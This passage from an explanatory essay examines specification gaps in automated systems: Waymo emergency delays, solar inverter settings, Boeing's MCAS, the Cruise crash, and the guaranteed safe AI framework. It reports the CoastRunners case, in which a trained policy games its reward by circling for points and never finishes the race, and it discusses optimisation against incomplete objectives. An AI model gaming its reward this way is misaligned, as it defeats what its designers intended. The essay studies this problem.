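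Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address this cause, but another emergency could produce a different surge. San Francisco therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. The city also reports that during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without an effective response.

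Waymo does not attribute the delays to a learned component. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

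Electricity grids have had the same problem with controllers that were not learned. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 Hz, slightly over its normal 50 Hz. This was harmless while there were few installations, but by about 2011 there were enough that disconnecting them all at once would have removed several gigawatts, more than the European grid's fast reserves could replace. In 2012, before this happened, Germany made grid operators responsible for modifying hundreds of thousands of installations. The original rules lacked a requirement to spread the disconnections over a range of frequencies.

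### A false assumption

In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused a short circuit on a high-voltage power line, and nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation stopped within moments. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the largest share of the loss came from inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. These inverters were set to disconnect at once if the frequency fell below 57 Hz. The grid's frequency stayed close to its normal 60 Hz, but the fault briefly distorted the voltage, and the inverters calculated a much lower frequency.

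The engineers who chose the inverters' settings assumed that a nearly instantaneous measurement would reflect the grid's frequency. The settings lacked a delay that would have made the inverters disconnect only if the low reading persisted. The inverters contained no learned component, and the grid recovered without a widespread blackout.

In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, a single false sensor reading made the aircraft's MCAS software push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software that did what Boeing had specified, but a false assumption about people contributed to the crashes.

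Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The redesigned software meets requirements that the original specification lacked. It compares two sensors, does not activate if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

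### A quantity nobody constrained

In 2016, OpenAI trained a policy to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the route. The policy learned to circle in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, hitting them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the policy still scored about 20% higher than human players did on average.

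The reward did not include progress along the course. Unlike the previous gaps, training led the policy to this one. A hand-written rule causes harm only when circumstances expose a gap in it, whereas training moves a policy towards a gap whenever exploiting it raises the reward.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this effect mathematically. In its model, people value several quantities that compete for the same resources, but the objective includes only some of them. The paper derives conditions under which optimising that objective for long enough makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad. In the server hall, a policy rewarded only for saving energy would run the fans faster whenever that saved some chilled water, however loud they became. A noise limit would prevent this, but the policy might then make something else worse that nobody had measured.

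### Whether comparison with a person would expose the gaps

Supporters of a human standard can cite the Cruise crash. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation." That standard applies even if nobody foresaw a person under the car. UN Regulation 157 relies on its careful-driver standard for the same reason.

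The other side replies that for many tasks there is no such person, and that people can miss the same things as the designers. The cases support each side in part:

| Case | Would comparison with a competent person expose the gap? |
|---|---|
| Cruise car moving after the collision | Yes, a driver would have checked first |
| Waymo cars at dark signals | Partly, since a driver would not wait for remote confirmation, but no driver has a fleet to manage |
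| Solar inverters | No, because nobody does this task by hand |
| MCAS | Not reliably, because Boeing's mistake was about how competent pilots would react |
| Boat race | Only by watching how people play, because the policy had the higher score |

A standard based on human drivers can also be too lenient. The pedestrian landed about 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph and hit her 0.78 seconds later. The model driver in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, so that driver would have hit her too. A machine could have stopped in time by braking at 5.2 m/s² immediately, or at 6.9 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, and both rates are possible on a dry road.

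Exponent states in its summary that the first collision may have been unavoidable, while Koopman, using calculations from the same analysis, argues that immediate braking would have prevented it. The arithmetic supports Koopman if the brakes respond quickly. He also criticises the analysis for switching between the standards of a capable machine, an immature machine and a reasonable human driver when judging the car. A comparison with a person is therefore useful only if someone fixes the standard before the accident.

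Evidence also supports the objection about shared blind spots. Koopman reports that Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track the pedestrian in such a crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Indonesian investigators of the first 737 Max crash found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, so an independent assessor following those guidelines might have accepted the same assumptions.

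Hazard analysis can find some gaps in a specification without a human performer. Analysts using STPA ask how the command "pull over after a collision" could cause harm, and one answer is that someone may be under the car. That answer is easy to give in hindsight, and analysts may leave it out if they consider the scenario absurd. But by asking the question they at least have to consider the scenario, and the method works equally well for inverters, which have no human counterpart.

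### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework for proving that AI systems are safe. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

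The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The framework resembles the proofs for cars and aircraft described earlier, but its proponents want to extend it to much more capable AI. They consider testing alone too weak for systems whose failures could be catastrophic, because testers can try only a small share of the possible situations.

The cases above show how such a proof could fail to prevent harm. An engineer could correctly prove that a Waymo car never enters a dark junction without confirmation, using a world model that contains one car and a remote worker who always answers promptly. Cars waiting for confirmation would still block the street and delay the ambulance. To prevent this, the world model would have to include the queue for remote help, and the specification would have to limit how long cars may block a street.

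Critics doubt that anyone can complete either part for an open environment. Rueß and Burton define an open context as one that nobody can specify fully enough to state the desirable behaviour under all conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare objectives for AI with commercial contracts, which never cover every eventuality. Courts and shared norms help to fill the gaps in contracts, but a machine that optimises a written objective has no such help unless designers build it in. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), focuses on the world model. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that for many serious threats nobody has a model accurate enough for a proof to hold in the physical world.

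These objections are strongest against a specification of all harm and weaker for a system with a narrow task. The server hall's owner does not need a theory of human welfare to require that the air stay below 32 °C, and a proof that the controller meets that requirement is valuable even if the requirement doesn't cover effects on the neighbours. The clauses missing from the Cruise, Waymo and MCAS specifications were also easy to write once someone had thought of them, but hard to think of in advance. A verifier cannot find such missing clauses because it checks only the specification it is given.

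Zheng and colleagues propose using large language models to look for missing assumptions in requirements. They would treat the results as suggestions and check them independently, since a model, like its users, can miss a gap.

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has funded work on the guaranteed-safe approach. The programme planned to build tools for writing world models and specifications, and to demonstrate them in areas such as electricity grids. A grid is a favourable test because engineers know its equations far better than those of a city street. Even so, proving that solar plants stay connected during a fault would require a model of how each inverter measures frequency while the voltage is distorted.
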